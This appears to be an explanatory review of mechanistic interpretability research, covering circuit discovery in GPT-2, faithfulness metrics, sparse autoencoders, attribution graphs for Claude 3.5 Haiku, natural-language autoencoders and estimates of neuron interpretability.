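| Name movers | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Do the name movers' job if someone ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues tested the roles separately. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

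Removing the name movers changes what the backup heads do, so ablation alters the mechanism it is meant to reveal. The account also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward networks running while they studied the circuit, and when they removed all of these networks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They also report that the circuit failed the hardest of the tests they devised for it.

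### Scoring the circuit

A circuit's faithfulness is usually a percentage. Researchers subtract the wrong name's score from the right name's score, which gives the right name's lead (the "logit difference"), and compare the lead in the circuit with the lead in the full model:

faithfulness = 100 × (lead with only the circuit working) / (lead in the full model)

The average lead in GPT-2 small is 3.56. The published faithfulness of the circuit is 87%, which corresponds to a lead of about 3.1.

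To test the circuit alone, researchers must replace the activations of everything outside it. Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences with three different names. A head replaced this way still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name appeared twice. Replacing its output with zeros would remove both kinds of information, so the circuit would have to supply more of the information itself to pass the same test.

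Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices of this kind. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They must also decide whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' choices, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

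*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the online summary by Miller and colleagues, reports that the GPT-2 circuit scores higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", if John is the giver in both. The score also rises with the number of sentences in the average that replaces the other heads. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% only by averaging over about four sentences. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

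A circuit can also match the full model well on average but fail on particular sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the sentences on which the two differed most, and found that the circuit failed to match the model even on some ordinary examples of the task.

### 15,840 combinations of settings

These disagreements are about how to score a single circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity*, which Ajay Pravin Mahale published in August 2026, examines what happens when the analysis is repeated from scratch. Software now finds circuits by estimating how much each connection between components, called an edge, affects the output and keeping the most important edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when divided into components in the usual way.

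Mahale varied seven choices: the quantity used to rank edges, the type of ablation, the altered sentences that supply replacement activations, the metric for judging the circuit, the threshold that sets its size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the sentences. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before running it. One of the seven ranking options crashed in all 220 of its runs, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, so 7,561 yielded a result.

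A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that a company might file with a regulator. The main version states whether the behaviour sits mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. That makes nine possible statements. Mahale measured disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

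F = 1 − [Σ n_c(n_c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n_c is the number that give statement c, and Σ is the sum over all statements. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, of which 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is then 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69.

Pairs of GPT-2 analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time, when an even split among the nine possible statements would give about 89%. Mahale had decided in advance that anything clearly above 20% would count as unstable. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Overall, 47.9% of the analyses placed the behaviour in early layers and 43.6% in late layers. Even in the simplest version, which was written for a person affected by the system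 and had only two possible statements, pairs disagreed 39.5% of the time, when the maximum is about 50%.

Fixing one setting lowered the flip rate only a little. The rate fell to 59.4% when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same metric, and it stayed above 70% when any one of the other six choices was fixed instead. Nearly all circuits passed the threshold under one metric, but only 22% to 37% passed under each of the other three, so more than half the results come from that one metric.

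### How much is due to size

Circuit size made a larger difference. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and most had either 10 (2,492 circuits) or 10,000 (2,067 circuits). In Wang and colleagues' account, the mechanism runs through many layers and the name movers are near the end. A 10-edge circuit might include only those last steps, while a 10,000-edge circuit includes almost everything. The two most common statements therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, because "late" and "early" could describe different parts of one mechanism.

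Circuit size also affects how much the circuits appear to overlap. The median pair shared 4% of its combined edges. But if a ten-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the overlap is only 0.1%, even though the two don't conflict.

Mahale therefore also compared circuits only with others of the same size, and did the same for random sets of edges.

| Flip rate | Circuits found by the software | Random circuits |
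|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The software looks worse than chance in the first row because of circuit size. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component, so all such sets produce the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, those the software found agree with one another more often than random ones do, so they carry information about the model.

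The remaining 27% is still above Mahale's limit, and it averages over very different circuit sizes. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit led to the same statement, but at sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. Circuits small enough to read are therefore in the range where conclusions differ most.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different design, but had not run it when the paper came out. Larger models have more layers and components, and Mahale doesn't predict whether that would raise or lower the flip rate.

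### Different circuits with the same function

One objection is that two circuits can contain different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the input. For example, given A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C, a model should output D. The researchers built sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

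The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined edges, and circuits for rarer tokens were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences affected what the circuits did.

They began with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The average gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition the added edges came from. Specialised edges should have helped mainly in their own condition. In the four larger models, edges common to at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

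In a further test that didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers ran each model on a sequence from one frequency band but inserted activations from a sequence in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer to the sequence that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time. These models evidently represent the answer in the same way for rare and common tokens.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the right answer was a token from the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. Separate ablations had confirmed that six of these transformers used attention heads for one rule and feed-forward networks for the other. This time, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The main result also held on a second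 task, choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. If either of two connections can carry a signal, the search can delete one but not both, and tiny differences in the data determine which one it deletes. Repeated searches within a single frequency band support this explanation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits worked just as well on one another's data.

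### How far the two studies conflict

Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable. If they were, they should get the same sentences right and the same ones wrong. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. Some agreement is inevitable, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of sentences even if their mistakes are unrelated. Mahale therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than accuracy alone would produce and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.015 overall and never higher than 0.047 at any circuit size.

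This shows that the circuits don't behave identically, but not that they use different mechanisms. The ten-edge circuits, a third of the total, were right only about 51% of the time. Guessing between the two names would do roughly as well, and two series of guesses wouldn't agree either. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on whether their few mistakes fall on the same sentences. Two such circuits could share the mechanism behind their correct answers and differ only in what causes their errors.

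Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how often the circuits agreed on individual examples, which was 78% to 93% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average and so would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples by chance. The researchers' argument depends instead on adding edges and swapping activations, which Mahale did not do.

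Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one procedure and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the procedure. They also used different search methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly removed edges one by one, measuring the effect each time. Mahale's methods estimate the importance of each edge separately and keep the highest-ranked edges, which may not connect. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method of that type at the same circuit sizes, the circuits in their four larger models recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% with their main method. The poor accuracy of Mahale's smallest circuits may therefore be due to the search method.

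Both studies imply that a single search does not find *the* circuit for a behaviour. They would conflict directly only if Mahale's accurate circuits also worked differently from one another when tested by adding edges or swapping activations.

The 73.2% figure is the wrong evidence for the strong method-relative thesis, because many of Mahale's circuits passed different tests or hardly performed the task, unlike the rival explanations of the XOR network. The disagreement among circuits of equal size is better evidence, though that comparison still includes poor circuits. A stricter study would admit only circuits that do the task well under every metric and then count how many of their statements conflict.

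### Noise in the search and differences between prompts

More data or better methods would remove some of the variation between circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They measured the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a fast approximation that many search tools use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

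They also resampled the data at random and repeated the search. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their combined edges on average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 80%.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced this noise with a better approximation. The older method changes one input into another in small steps and averages how sensitive the output is to an edge at each step. It weights all steps equally, even though the edge's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. The new method weights each step by the change in the edge's activation. The circuits it found from different samples of sentences overlapped with one another at least as much as the older method's did, and often more.

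In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead choose edges by voting. They run the search on many random subsets of the data and keep only the edges it selects consistently. They can then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing a limited number of examples would not change which edges they keep. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, their circuit has 58% fewer edges than the standard method's and is equally accurate.

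The proof doesn't cover a change of metric or ablation, and those choices mattered more than the choice of sentences in Mahale's study. Fixing the random seed, which selected the sentences, lowered the flip rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Mahale's statements are coarse, so circuits from different samples may have differed in ways that the statements didn't capture. But sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement about early and late layers.

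Some of the variation comes from how the score is calculated. Faithfulness on a single sentence is the circuit's lead divided by the full model's lead, which can be close to zero. If the full model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 1,100%, although the leads differ by only 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely bad scores on individual sentences arise this way and don't indicate a defective circuit.

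Wu and colleagues still found differences between phrasings when they used their better method. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits for indirect object identification also differed between templates. Models trained to have mostly zero weights tend to have smaller circuits, but they still used different circuits for different templates.

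Méloux and colleagues found that phrasing caused less variation. When they paraphrased the prompts, their circuits shared 80% of their edges on average, more than when they resampled the data. But they did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual sentences.

Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses several algorithms for what people regard as one task. The Pythia results show that low overlap alone can't establish this. Wu and colleagues do report one case in which the difference affected the model's behaviour. They changed a circuit from one sentence in a way that was supposed to favour plural verbs, but on another sentence the change favoured singular verbs. Testing circuits from each template on all the others would show how common such cases are.

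If they are common, the original question may be about the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit, rather than the set that people would solve in the same way. By that definition, "how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects" might be several questions, and the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified might explain only some of them.

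## Learned features and the partial tracing of a deployed model

The circuits in GPT-2 consist of attention heads and connections, which are built into the model's design. Researchers who study larger models often use parts learned from data instead. They train a second network to break activations down into features, which are patterns that represent a property of the input or the upcoming output, and then trace how the features affect one another. They use features rather than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

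### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for such neurons, which some researchers questioned in 2026, is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction across many neurons. Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three features affect the first neuron, so its activation alone doesn't identify any of them. To measure one feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and add the results. If only f₁ is active, with strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the correct strengths. But if all three features are equally active, the neurons' activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active.

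Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, where most concepts are rare. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give the word "serendipitous" as an example.

### Training a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to find these directions. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. In the standard design, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out, the two steps are:

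z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_pre and b_enc are offsets. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the original version, training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

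The first term, for reconstruction, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, for sparsity, is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ. Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, the offsets are zero, x is (2, 0) and λ is 0.1.

| Feature activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
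| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 0.1975 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first two rows rebuild the vector perfectly, but the one with a single active feature has a lower loss because its sparsity term is smaller. The third row has the lowest loss because it slightly understates the feature's strength, a side effect of the sparsity term known as shrinkage. A newer design, TopK, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

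*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of sparse autoencoders to language models, and within a year researchers had trained dictionaries of features for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The features come without names, so researchers label each one by reading the passages in which it is most active, or by having a language model read them.

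The size of the dictionary affects which features appear in it. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. In absorption, a related problem, specific features take over part of a general feature's role. This can leave a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

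Two dictionaries can be compatible even when one splits a feature that the other keeps whole, as a street map and a road atlas are. Because features can split this way, nobody can say how many a model has without first choosing a level of detail.

### Do the features belong to the model?

If a dictionary listed the features that a model really uses, training the dictionary again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one feed-forward network in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

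The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each one with a partner in the other dictionary, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it back. A feature counted as shared if both vectors led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

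Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary concerned characters inside longer words.

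Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older design with a sparsity term. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design and with longer training, and less with larger dictionaries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

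Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the missing features matter less than one would expect from their number. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features, those likely to reappear, accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare surface forms of text.

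They also found that unstable features reflect structure that does recur. In artificial data, autoencoders recovered the right group of directions (the "subspace") even though the individual directions within it were non-identifiable, much as two surveyors can agree about a field when one measures along its edges and the other along its diagonals. The strong method-relative thesis therefore holds for some individual features but not for the subspaces they belong to.

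Even a feature that reappears every time might be wrong, and real models have no known set of correct features to check it against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used data with known features and found that autoencoders could reconstruct the data well while recovering few of those features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that an autoencoder's behaviour can't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

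### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether the standard scores for features could distinguish a trained model from a random one. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they ran the trained models but replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so the input had no consistent structure.

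A language model wrote an explanation of each of 100 features from every autoencoder. Using only the explanation, it then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

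One possible reason is that a random network preserves structure already in its input. If each token starts with its own vector, random weights will turn it into another vector specific to that token, and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Consistent with this, the random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in both early and late layers, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

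Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. An explanation can correctly predict when a feature is active and still reveal nothing about the model beyond the words it received. They don't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, and they note that earlier work on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks.

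### A practical test and a disagreement about it

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help detect prompts from users who intend harm. They compared the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

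The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts when they used the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

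Features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws with simpler methods as well.

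Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments don't test whether autoencoders decompose activations correctly. Even with a perfect decomposition, a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one. The Google DeepMind team had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of these results. One of its members replied to Marks that such a large gap suggests a failure to find the right concepts. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the autoencoder missed it.

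Marks's objection is convincing for the probes that used only a few features. It doesn't explain the linear probe's lower score on rebuilt activations, because that probe could use every feature at once. That lower score is direct evidence that the decomposition was incomplete.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

A dictionary describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. Anthropic's researchers used transcoders to trace the computation. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward network's output from the network's input, so it can replace the network. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one.

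For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then publicly available from Anthropic. Such a transcoder imperfectly reproduces the computation it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted one into an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts.

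For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the missing part of the output back in as "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

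The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on one another. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight that connects them:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

A short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers remove the weaker ones and group related features by hand.

One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. According to the graph, both routes contribute:

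1. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate features related to Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through features that promote that particular word.
4. A weaker "shortcut" runs from the Dallas features straight to the features that promote "Austin".

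Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 98%, to "Sacramento", at 97%. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although places outside the United States needed a stronger intervention. If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping the state features should not have had this effect. The graph leaves out much of the computation, but the researchers could still use it to control the answer, which supports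 the graded thesis.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, judging for themselves what counted as satisfying. The published examples come from the successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method works badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of internal reasoning, and on questions about why a model did *not* do something.

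Fixing the attention patterns can leave the most interesting step out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features for the token after "(B", but not to anything that explained why 1945 was right. Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" early on and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that word. Earlier research on induction heads had already explained this, so the new method explains less than that research for such prompts.

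Error nodes can also hide the whole process. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may hide a real process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. If so, the cross-layer graph is wrong about that process, and the case supports only the weak form of the method-relative thesis.

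More generally, they compared the effects of interventions on the replacement model with those on the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Reading an attribution graph can take a specialist more than an hour. Newer methods instead produce sentences about activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models that answer questions about activations, an approach it calls non-mechanistic. Researchers train these models on examples whose answers they already know, which limits what the models can learn to report.

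Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They use two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the other, AR, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

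A natural language autoencoder uses the same reconstruction term as a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations from a written description instead of a list of features. The trained versions explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The researchers have released versions for several open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* a collaboration with Anthropic on Neuronpedia, a website where people can try them.

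Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated one of the attribution-graph studies of Haiku on Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model. Opus had to write a second line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku had activated features for "rabbit" before starting the line, and the descriptions of Opus's activations at the same point also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one vector from the original description and another from the edited one, then pushed Opus's activations along the difference between them. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

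The descriptions have also helped researchers find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was giving too much weight to the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

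These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they sometimes contain false statements about the text the model has read, such as naming a king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The loss rewards a text for helping to rebuild the vector, whether or not its statements are true. The descriptions also don't show how the model computed the activation, and another large language model writes them by a process that is just as hard to inspect. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including attribution graphs.

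## How many neurons are interpretable: from under 2% to about 90%

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons had seemed almost impossible to interpret. In a 2023 study at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The same year, a rater at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. The median feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 12.

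Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, gives a far higher figure. Cammarata started the OpenAI study and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The figure is for neuron poles, and each neuron has two, one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with published weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

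If the 90% estimate is right, researchers could do without trained dictionaries for many purposes. Everyone who studies a model's neurons starts from the same list, whereas two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a single problem, though, because the two counts used different models, tools and definitions of success.

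### What changed between the counts

Cammarata's best evidence that a model's design affects how interpretable its neurons are comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Early interpretability researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The original design still produced messy late layers when Cammarata retrained it, so better tools alone can't explain the improvement. The effect of design is harder to isolate in language models, because GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B also differ in size and training data.

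One difference in design affects the count directly. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero. Many newer models, including Qwen and Llama, use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is 2, SiLU gives 1.76, so an up value of 3 produces an activation of 5.3 and an up value of −3 produces −5.3. If the gate is −4, an up value of 3 produces only −0.2. The activation scales the fixed pattern that the neuron adds to the residual stream, so a strongly negative activation has as much effect as a strongly positive one, but in the opposite direction.

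Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately can raise the percentage a lot. Suppose ten neurons each have one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative. The share with a single function is 0% if we count whole neurons and 100% if we count each sign separately.

The choice of tool and the treatment of weak activations matter too. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic*:

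| What someone examines | What the neuron seems to respond to | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest activations | The *Titanic* | One |
| Weak activations as well | The *Titanic*, other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period | One with offshoots, or several related ones |
| Only the text before each activation | The *Titanic* and some contexts with no obvious connection to it | Several unrelated ones |
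| The next word as well | The *Titanic*, and places where "boat" comes next | One, or two related ones |

An automated tool had reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata says most apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be like this on closer inspection.

It is also unclear what counts as a single job for a neuron. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it has several apparently unrelated jobs. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which would make the combination arbitrary. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

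Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron comes to detect new things during training that develop from what it already detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might seem polysemantic to someone who hadn't watched it develop, but its history explains how its inputs are connected. Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more than how many there are. This seems right, because when the mixture is arbitrary, knowing one thing a neuron detects doesn't help predict the others.

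A determined observer can find a link between almost any two things. A V shape is a plausible link between cats and cars, but people might also find plausible links within a truly arbitrary mixture. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the percentage either, and warns against treating it as precise, but put it back into the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. About 97% of the neurons in the sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations, but the samples were small.

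### What strong activations do

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study with more formal measurements. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a "mixture of experts" design. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One shared expert processes every token.

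They first asked how many neurons a model needs at any moment. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and set the others to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations and raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A description of the neuron at those extremes therefore covers most of its effect, although it may be wrong about the other 94% of activations. Cammarata is wary of applying the same percentiles to every neuron, because neurons differ in how often they are active.

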